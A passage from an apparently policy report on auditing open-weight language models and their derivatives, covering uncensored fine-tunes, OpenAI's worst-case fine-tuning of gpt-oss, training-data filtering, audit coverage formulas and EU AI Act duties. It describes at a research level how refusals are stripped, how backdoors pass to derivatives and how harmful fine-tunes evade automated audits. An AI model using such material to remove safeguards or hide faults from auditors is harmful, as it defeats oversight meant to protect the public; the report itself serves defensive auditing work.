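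Use is more concentrated than supply. One family, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is a standard option in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, several months before the number of uncensored models surged. An auditor could therefore learn more by testing the few models that are easy to install than by sampling from the thousands available.

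Compressed copies are similarly concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of them, while 61% of the people who made original uncensored models published only one. Removing an original does not remove its copies, which may be under other accounts, in other formats or on other sites.

### Looser licences and thinner documentation

Modifications can also remove information that would help a derivative's users. Laufer and colleagues compared licences along 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child had a different licence in about 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. When the licence changed, the most common replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such rules.

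*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports the opposite trend in downloads, where licences allowing any use are losing ground to licences with an acceptable-use policy. Both findings can be true, because the first counts every link equally and the second gives most weight to a few popular models. The most-downloaded models may increasingly come with restrictions that many of their less popular derivatives drop.

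Looser terms can mislead a model's users about what the original developer allowed, but they do not make the model more capable of harm. Whether a modifier is legally required to pass on the original terms is a separate question.

Model cards also tend to get shorter from parent to child. The phrases that mark an automatically generated card appeared in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantised copies, which suggests that they come from training software. If an auditor finds a flaw in a base model and the developer describes it on the model card, the cards of derivatives with the same flaw may omit the warning.

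### Testing what a base model could become

Supporters of core-only audits have a good reply to much of this. Besides testing a base model as released, an auditor can remove its safeguards, train it for harm and measure the result. If the most dangerous version a skilled team can make is still not very dangerous, ordinary developers are unlikely to make a worse one by accident.

OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, using OpenAI's own training system.

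They made three kinds of modified model:

- One had its refusals removed. It refused almost no unsafe requests and could still do as well on general benchmarks as before.
- One had further training in biology, with specialist data and a web browser.
- One had further training in cybersecurity, on 264 practice challenges in which the model must break into a system or decode a hidden message.

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified models with three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats.

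#### What the modified models could do

The biology results show why testing only the released model is not enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It remained well below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

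The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

Training for cybersecurity made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and without hints no model could complete any of the exercises in a simulated computer network. The released model had not refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

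OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues describe the release's added risk as small but caution that the results are noisy.

#### How far to trust the result

The study is strong evidence about what someone could have done to gpt-oss in 2025 with similar methods. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training system. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same training. Those models' worst versions may be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

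It is not a true upper limit. The training data were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Wallace and colleagues expect that restoring it might produce further gains. Most of the tests measure the knowledge and problem-solving an attacker would need, not success in an actual attack.

The conclusion also depends partly on which other models were available. A release can look harmless because similar models already exist. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level even if none of them is a clear step up, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

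Casper and colleagues found in their survey that few developers report such tests. Repeating them for every base model would be expensive. Even at $1 million per model, testing the roughly 460 Qwen models would cost $460 million.

### Removing the hazard before release

If a model never learned something dangerous, a later developer has nothing to unlock. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering of their training data for this reason.

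To test how durable the result is, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about hazardous biology and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

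The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone with that hardware could easily run it for longer. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The data set and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, even though these cover only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

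Reducing the amount of hazardous text may not be enough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets and filtered out some especially hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

#### Making the gap harder to fill

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

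| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone (million tokens) | Filtering and suppression (million tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, though the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model. General ability declined little, but knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell more.

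Even the best result, two million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the text that the largest model was originally trained on. Filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens, which seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that it held for 300 million. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. This study measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve just from picking up the vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Their models were also larger and had much more training. An auditor who reads that a safeguard survives a certain amount of fine-tuning should check what the study counted as failure.

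*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested confining hazardous knowledge to one part of the model during training so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. Undoing the deletion took as many fine-tuning steps as undoing strict filtering.

#### What filtering cannot remove

Filtering training data suits knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but it seems to work poorly against tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a tendency does not require precise knowledge, so removing documents does not prevent it. Filtering would therefore do little to protect against lost refusals or emergent misalignment.

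A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage with the answer, their filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that the model may add little then, because anyone who can find the passage can also read it.

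### Which added risks an auditor can anticipate

Testing modified versions of a base model works best for hazards already in its weights. Before release, an auditor can remove the model's refusals, make the standard quantised copies and try several kinds of harmless fine-tuning. Four other sources of risk are harder to anticipate.

An auditor can train a model on the hazardous data available at the time, as OpenAI did, but not on data that derivatives may later use, such as private photographs, stolen documents or unpublished research. This matters even more for models whose training data was filtered, because an attacker with better data may be able to teach them what the filtering left out.

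**New tools.** OpenAI gave its modified models a browser and a command line. A later developer may connect the same weights to a better search system or to software that divides a long task among several models. Many of the failures in the cybersecurity tests came from poor planning and tool use, so better software could raise the scores without changing the weights.

**Merges.** The other parent may come from a developer whom the auditor has never heard of, or may not exist yet.

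In late 2025 someone released a program that largely automated removing refusals from models. 10a Labs counted about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Worst-case tests in early 2025 could have shown that refusals could be removed, but not that removing them was about to become so easy.

Even a perfect worst-case test would not measure how many people use the dangerous versions. Suppose a family of models has a million conversations a month, and the risk of serious harm per conversation is one in 100,000 with safeguards and one in 1,000 without them. If everyone uses the safe versions, the expected number of harms is ten a month. If 1% of conversations move to versions without safeguards, the total rises to about 20. If 10% move, it rises to 109. A worst-case test could find the one-in-1,000 figure,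 but only data on the derivatives could show whether the share of conversations that move is 1% or 10%.

| Modification | What an ordinary audit of the parent misses | Could testing modified versions anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | Refusals that weaken by accident | Partly, with repeated trials on varied data |
| Narrow training on flawed data | Misbehaviour in unrelated subjects | Only if the auditor tries a similar flaw |
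| Merging | Faults from another parent, or a dangerous combination of skills | Only for parents that already exist |
| Quantising | Refusals that flip because of rounding | Mostly, for standard formats |
| Adding a likeness | Images of a particular person | Only that it is possible, not who the victims will be |
| Deliberate removal of safeguards | Whatever the refusals were hiding | Yes for capability, no for the amount of use |
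| Connecting new tools | Tasks that the model could not finish alone | Only for tools available at the time |

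## Choosing what to audit and calculating coverage

A core-only audit can miss a harm because the model at fault descends from nothing on the list, because the fault arose after the audited model, or because the test failed to find it. Coverage is therefore the product of three shares:

coverage = *D* × *I* × *T*

- *D*, for descent, is the share of all harm-weighted use that belongs to the audited models and their descendants. Harm-weighted use is the *u* × *h* of the first section.
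- *I*, for inheritance, is the share of that harm that comes from faults already present in an audited model.
- *T*, for testing, is the chance that the audit detects those faults, weighted by the harm they do.

### Three hypothetical cases

In these invented cases, descent and detection stay the same and only the inherited share changes:

| Hypothetical case | Descent | Inherited | Detected | Coverage |
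|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly inherited risk | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Mixed risk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Mostly added risk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7% |

The 0.9 is the share of models that Ma and colleagues traced to 161 bases. Their sample favours large families and they counted models, so the share of harm-weighted use could be quite different. The 0.8 is an assumption and probably generous.

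A backdoor in a popular base model would be close to the first case. Fine-tunes made for misuse and adapters that depict real people would be close to the last.

Coverage cannot exceed the smallest of the three shares, because multiplying a number by a share of 1 or less cannot increase it. In the mostly added case, an audit that included every root and never missed a fault would cover only 10% of the risk. Adding more base models to the list would raise coverage from 7% to 8% at most.

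An auditor will rarely know the shares precisely, so should give a range. If descent is between 0.7 and 0.9, inheritance between 0.3 and 0.7, and detection between 0.5 and 0.8, coverage is between about 11% and 50%.

The calculation also has to treat each hazard separately. Suppose that half the harm in a family comes from backdoors and half from lost refusals. Derivatives inherit 90% of the backdoor harm, and the audit detects 90% of that. For lost refusals, both figures are 10%. Averaging the rates across hazards before multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25% of the family's risk, but the correct figure is 41%. If the detection rates were swapped, the averaged calculation would still give 25%, but the correct figure would be 9%.

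### What worst-case testing changes

Testing modified versions of a base model raises the second share, because the audit can then find some hazards that derivatives add. If *w* is the share of added risk that the modified versions reproduce, *I* becomes

*I* + (1 − *I*) × *w*

With *w* at 0.6, coverage rises from 36% to 58% in the mixed case and from 7% to 46% in the mostly added case, but only from 68% to 71% in the mostly inherited case. For adapters that depict real people, *w* is close to zero, so the extra testing adds almost nothing.

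In these higher figures, "detect" has a weaker meaning, because the extra testing does not identify the dangerous derivatives. Reporting coverage with and without the second term would be clearer.

### Ranking the base models

The list of models to audit should cover as much harm-weighted use as the budget allows. An auditor can draw it up in five steps:

1. Choose one hazard, and leave out models that cannot cause it.
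2. Estimate how much use each remaining model gets.
3. Put each model in a rough band of harm per use, such as 1, 10 or 1,000.
4. For each root, add up use times harm for the root and all its descendants.
5. Pick the root with the highest total, remove everything it covers, recalculate, and repeat until the money runs out.

Step 2 needs better data than raw download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts one download per user per day, and in some analyses excludes downloads of models more than a year old, to limit the effect of automated requests. An auditor concerned with search tools should include these older models. The study can also credit a derivative model's downloads to its base model, which is step 4 without the harm bands. The study's public dashboard uses less precise counts.

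Step 3 has little evidence behind it, so wide harm bands reflect what is known better than precise scores would. Software has a public register of known vulnerabilities, but Ma and colleagues found nothing comparable for models. They searched user discussions for reports of problems instead, and only 8.9% of the candidates for applications, models and data sets turned out to be real. Of the confirmed issues, 325 were for models.

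Step 5 is a greedy method, meaning it takes the best available choice each time without looking ahead. It gives the best possible list if no families overlap, and otherwise still covers at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best list of the same length would cover. Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024), in *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, credit this result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher in 1978. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. The 63% is a share of the best list's coverage, not of all risk, so a greedy list could still cover very little risk if the best list did too.

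An auditor with a coverage target instead of a budget can run the same steps until total coverage reaches the target. If some audits cost more than others, the auditor should pick models by new coverage per dollar, then choose either that set or the best single model the budget allows, whichever covers more. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives a guarantee for this method of at least half of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 32%, of the best possible coverage within the budget.

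### An example with one merge

Suppose an auditor can do only two audits and has three candidate roots, A, B and C, whose families carry 40, 25 and 30 units of risk. A merge of a model from A's family with one from B's, together with the merge's descendants, carries another 20 units.

If the merge is counted with both parents, A has 60 units, B has 45 and C has 30. Ranking by these totals would select A and B, which together cover 85 of the 115 units. The greedy method also selects A first, but B then adds only 25 units because A already covers the merge. C adds 30, so the method selects C next and covers 90.

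That result depends on counting the merge as covered once the auditor has tested either parent. This is reasonable for a fault that both parents share. It is wrong for a fault that only one parent has, and the auditor may prefer to split the merge's risk between the parents or to count it only after testing both:

| Models audited | Either parent is enough | Split equally | Both parents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
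| A and B | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| A and C | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B and C | 75 | 65 | 55 |

Under the second and third rules, auditing A and B is the better choice. Splitting the risk also removes the overlap, so a simple ranking gives the best list. If both parents are needed, the 63% guarantee no longer applies, because it requires each model to add less as the list grows. Here, B adds 25 units if audited alone but 45 if audited after A.

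For a composite such as Eagle2.5-8B, whose two parts came from different companies, either of the stricter rules is safer. The choice of rule will seldom matter much if the audit list contains only roots, because merges make up only about 2% of the lineage graph. It matters more if the list also includes popular derivatives, which always overlap with their own roots. An auditor should then credit a derivative only with the risk that first appears in it and passes to its descendants.

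### Sampling the derivatives

Auditing base models alone can't cover the risk that derivatives add, so the auditor also needs to test some derivatives. There are too many to test them all, but a random sample can give an upper bound on how common a fault is among them.

If a share *p* of derivatives would fail a test, the chance that *n* randomly chosen derivatives all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had the side effect. If 300 randomly chosen derivatives all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all derivatives would fail.

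In a graph of 685,139 models, 1% is still about 6,850 models. The limit also applies only to the population the auditor sampled from, which has to include models with poor documentation or no recorded parent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, but each needs its own sample. If the 300 models consist of 75 fine-tunes, 75 adapters, 75 quantised copies and 75 merges, a clean result only puts an upper limit of about 4% on the failure rate in each group.

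A plain random sample will consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample in which a model's chance of selection is proportional to its use. If 300 of these draws produce no failures, models that would fail probably account for less than about 1% of use. A popular model may come up several times but needs only one test.

Neither sample is good at finding a rarely used model that does great harm. The hypothetical fraud model in the first section accounted for 0.05% of the conversations but five-sixths of the expected harm. A use-weighted sample of 300 would miss it 86% of the time. To catch such models, the auditor can weight the draws by harm band as well as use, and search model names and tags for words such as "uncensored".

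#### When the test is imperfect

The rule of three assumes that the test never misses a fault. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how often an automated audit misses one. They gave a language model the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to rate the danger from 0 to 10. They tested this audit on eight harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI models, all designed to evade ordinary checks, and five harmless ones.

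With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of harmless models, the best version caught 56.2% of harmful models. A version that could only run a standard set of harmful requests caught 19.4%. Many public derivatives are released without their training data, so the detection rate for them may be closer to 19.4% when someone has deliberately hidden the fault.

When a test misses some faults, a clean sample is weaker evidence that failures are rare. With 300 clean results, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1.8% if the test detects 56.2% of faults, and about 5% if it detects 19.4%. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag three of 300 harmless models on average, and the chance of it flagging none is only 5%. People would have to examine every flagged model before the auditor could count failures.

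### When to audit again

Published weights do not change, but an audit's conclusions can still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that conclusions from their most limited kind of audit have a "short half-life", and that certificates at their high-assurance level should degrade automatically after material changes. For open-weight models, any of these events should prompt a new audit or at least a new calculation of coverage:

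- The developer releases a new model in an audited family.
- A derivative passes a set share of harm-weighted use, or gains many descendants.
- Someone publishes a new way to remove safeguards, as happened in late 2025.
- The files under an audited model's name change.
- A sampled derivative fails in a way that its base did not.

The second of these will happen often. *Economies of Open Intelligence* took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks up to August 2025. Because the list kept changing, this came to 2,875 different models, which together accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's statement that 200 models account for half of downloads can therefore be true only within a single week, if at all. Keeping up with the list would have required about ten new audits a week.

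Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, cite a finding that only 12% of software projects specify which revision of a model they use, and report a similar result in their own data. The other projects get whatever files are under the model's name when they next download it. An audit report should therefore identify the exact files tested, and the auditor should check regularly that those files are still the ones being distributed.

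### Checking the intermediaries

*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that over 22% of recent downloads went to three accounts that mainly repackage other developers' models: lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community. The first alone received 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Auditing the original models does not show whether these accounts' files match them.

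Checking that an account's files match the originals takes much less work than a full audit. The auditor can compare the weights in a sample of each account's files with the originals, then compare the models' answers, as with any quantised copy. If all 60 files in a sample match, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of bad files, at 95% confidence. If an account also fine-tunes models, those models need the same tests as any other developer's.

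Auditors can also cover many files with one check by testing conversion software. The program llama.cpp runs language models on people's own computers, and its tools convert published models into the format it needs. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on it. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reports that llama.cpp's founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so one company now has a strong position in distributing models, converting them and setting the defaults for loading them. Lee and colleagues are concerned about who controls this software. Because so many models pass through the converter, a mistake in it could also alter thousands whose originals had passed every test. Testing the converter after each change would help auditors catch such mistakes.

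### What the parts would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", the cost of auditing frontier AI companies. A limited audit lasting weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A moderate audit lasting months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous high-assurance work might cost several million dollars a year. These audits include interviews and a review of company documents, so testing a single published model could cost less.

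The price of running benchmarks is the best available guide to the cost of auditing derivatives. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmarking costs have stayed constant or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. Running one software-engineering benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars, and testing how well GPT-4 handled long documents cost $5,000 in an earlier study. Small derivatives should be much cheaper to test.

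| Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Limited audits of ten base models | $3–6 million |
| Moderate audits of ten base models | $10 million or more |
| Limited audits of 161 base models | $48–97 million |
| Tests of 300 derivatives at $1,000 each | $300,000 |
| Tests of 300 derivatives at $5,000 each | $1.5 million |

At $1,000 a model, a sample of 300 derivatives costs $300,000, which is no more than one limited audit of a base model. An auditor who could afford to audit ten base models should probably audit nine and spend the rest on the sample.

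A fixed budget also means choosing between more audits and deeper ones. According to Brundage and colleagues, a limited audit cannot detect deliberate concealment or abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. Suppose $3 million buys either ten limited audits, which reach 70% of harm-weighted use and detect 40% of inherited faults, or three moderate ones, which reach 50% and detect 70%. Multiplying reach by detection rate gives 0.28 for the ten limited audits and 0.35 for the three moderate ones, so the three moderate audits are better.

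### The comparison with vaccination

Auditing the hubs of a network seems similar to vaccinating the people with the most contacts. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani) simulated an infection that spreads along links and that nodes can catch again after recovering. In a network with large hubs, immunising random nodes slowed the infection but did not eliminate it unless nearly every node was immune. When the most connected nodes were immunised first, the infection died out once about 16% of all nodes were immune. In a network whose nodes all had similar numbers of links, targeting the most connected ones made little difference.

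Immunising hubs works because an immune node cannot catch the infection and so cannot pass it on. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that immunisation in general protects more than the people who receive it. But auditing a base model does not, by itself, stop it from passing a backdoor to its derivatives. The comparison with immunisation holds only if the audit happens before release and the developer repairs or withholds a model that fails.

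The two processes also differ in timing. Contacts in an epidemic continue, so immunising a hub prevents later infections. A derivative gets its parent's weights once, when someone makes it, and later changes to the parent don't affect them. Added risk fits the comparison even less well, because it arises in the derivative and isn't inherited from the parent.

Even the 16% would not help, because it would come to about 110,000 models in the lineage graph, more than the number that have any children.

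### The comparison with large banks

Bank supervisors pay most attention to the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. It seems natural to give the same priority to the models that others build on. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a foundation model used by many financial firms meets the usual tests for a critical supplier: how much depends on it, how easily firms could replace it, and how concentrated their reliance is. No regime yet treats the provider of such a model as a critical supplier.

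The comparison is useful for deciding where to look, but supervisors of large banks can also make a bank hold more capital or stop a risky activity, and the bank continues to exist and answer to them. The same paper proposes concentration caps and systemic surcharges as well as assessment. An auditor of published weights cannot impose anything similar on the thousands of people who already have them.

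The danger from a base model is a defect that its derivatives share, like a faulty part that many car makers have already fitted. This also differs from the danger of a large bank, whose collapse hurts other banks because it owes them money. If Alibaba closed tomorrow, every Qwen derivative would still run.

The paper warns that if a whole sector uses one foundation model for its monitoring, all the monitors have the same blind spot. This applies to auditors too, so an auditor who tests thousands of derivatives with automated agents should use agents built on more than one family of models.

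### The comparison with software packages

Popular software packages are the closest comparison of the three. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) studied npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, where installing one package usually means trusting many others. Vetting the 1,500 packages that others most depend on would cut the average number of unvetted packages a user must trust by a factor of 10, and vetting 4,000 would cut it by a factor of 25. Software for language models also has hubs. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, the five most connected packages averaged 1,207 dependents.

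The npm calculation treats a vetted package as safe, which amounts to setting detection at 1. Under the proposal, the registry would also withhold each new release until it passed vetting, whereas the audits discussed here only report findings. Vetting would have to be repeated for each release, and one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would bring over 100,000 changed lines of code to read.

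The biggest difference is how fixes spread. A program that uses a package normally names it and fetches it from the registry, so a repaired version can replace the faulty one. Ma and colleagues found that 1,152 of 1,229 known flaws in the libraries behind language-model applications already had a fix, but 49% of applications still relied on a library with a known flaw. *Small World with High Risks* cites a similar finding for npm, where more than half of dependent packages were still affected after the fix came out.

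### Why fixes do not reach the copies

A fine-tune contains an altered copy of its parent's weights, rather than fetching them from somewhere else. The software equivalent is a fork, a project that starts as a copy of another and then develops separately. PANDA, a tool for analysing programs, began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and inherited a serious vulnerability from it. QEMU's developers later fixed the vulnerability, but the fix never reached PANDA's copy.

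Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, looked for such cases across public code. They traced faulty code from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities to 2.2 million forks that might be affected, then examined 195 cases in popular forks by hand and judged 135 (69%) to be real. Copying single files causes the same problem. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study in which the median delay before a fix reached other copies of a file was 27 weeks.

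Fixes are harder for model developers to apply than for maintainers of software forks, who can copy the few corrected lines. A repair to a model may change billions of numbers at once. Applications also seem to replace their models rarely. In the 323 projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied, model changes were about a third as common as library changes, and developers mostly added models without removing the old ones.

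How far a fix can travel depends on how someone made the derivative:

- **Applications that load the original by name.** If the developer replaces the files under the same name, projects that specify no revision will get the repaired model at their next download. Someone who took over the account could spread a backdoor in the same way.
- **Adapters.** An adapter can run on a repaired base, but it may not work as well there. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes a way to train adapters that keep working after the developer trains the base further. It does not help if the developer pretrains a new base from scratch, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.
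- **Full fine-tunes.** *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) subtracts the old base's weights from the fine-tune's and adds the difference to the new base. This should leave behind a fault that came from the old base, though it would carry over any fault that the fine-tuning added. Someone has to do it for every fine-tune and test the result.
- **Quantised copies.** Someone has to make a new copy from the repaired model, and users have to download it.

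A developer can also repair a derivative directly. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a safety patch that needs no further training, so an organisation that finds a fault in a fine-tune could patch it instead of blocking it or using it as it is. The patch protects only the copies to which someone applies it.

An auditor can account for this by multiplying coverage by the share of affected use that moves to repaired versions. If an audit covers 68% of the risk, as in the mostly inherited case, and a fifth of the affected use moves, the audit reduces total risk by about 14%. Finding the same faults before release could remove nearly all of the 68%.

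## Assigning the audits under current rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of the largest base models must test them, while almost nobody who modifies a model has to test the result. This resembles a core-only audit, but the EU selects base models by how much computation was used to train them, not by how many people use or build on them. Many of the small models with the most derivatives therefore need no testing.

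### Duties on the developers of base models

The Act sorts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model also poses a systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk partly as risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", so legislators had something like inheritance in mind.

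Only developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the weights.

Developers of other general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, have a copyright policy, and keep technical documentation that includes any evaluation results. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirement. The developer of a small open base model therefore doesn't have to test it or give regulators the results of any tests.

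A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. A model of this size would have to be trained on over 200 trillion tokens to reach it. The six small Qwen3 models that made up a fifth of Qwen's downloads in February 2026 have at most 8 billion parameters, so they are almost certainly below the threshold. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 1.55 billion downloads, probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, because it doesn't generate language.

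The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In principle, it could designate a small base model that has very many descendants. The threshold may also change. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

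### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act puts these duties on a model's "provider" but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes one. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the resulting uncertainty over whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply.

The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

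#### The test applied to a small fine-tune

Suppose that someone fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model above on 10,000 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That is 15 million tokens, so the compute is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷

The limit is a third of the original compute of 7.2 × 10²³, or 2.4 × 10²³. The fine-tune used one-millionth of the original compute, so it would have to be more than 333,000 times larger to pass the limit. If the original compute were unknown, the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10²², which is still about 46,000 times what the fine-tune used.

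On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, this fine-tune would take half an hour and cost $1. Reaching the limit would take one chip 19 years and cost about $330,000. For a base model trained with 10²⁵ operations, reaching the limit would cost about $4.6 million. By comparison, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in compute.

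| Derivative | Likely position of its maker under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Small fine-tune or adapter | Not a provider |
| Quantised copy | Not a provider, since rounding involves no training |
| Model with its refusals removed | Not a provider by the compute test, though the change could matter |
| Average of existing models | Unclear |
| Base model trained further on trillions of tokens | A provider, if the extra training passes one-third |
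| New model trained on another model's outputs | A provider if the new model is itself general-purpose, but the teacher's own training does not count towards its compute |

The rules are unclear about merged models. The Commission counts the training compute of all the combined weights toward a merged model's total, so a merge of two separately trained models, each with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would have 1.2 × 10²⁵ and pass the systemic-risk threshold without any new training. Whether its maker would become a provider depends on whether the second model's compute counts as part of the modification, and the guidelines' section on modifiers does not mention merges.

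The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the high threshold is meant to leave out most fine-tuning, and the guidelines add that few modifications may currently reach it. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission calls the compute test indicative, so the Commission could still treat a dangerous modification that used little compute as significant. A hobbyist may also be outside the rules because the rules cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

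Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification and its training data, unless the original model posed a systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed to pose one too, and the modifier also takes on the testing duties.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for saying that a model poses no systemic risk. If the risk exists despite the model's refusals, the base developer should arguably test the model with those refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

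### Changes and enforcement up to December 2026

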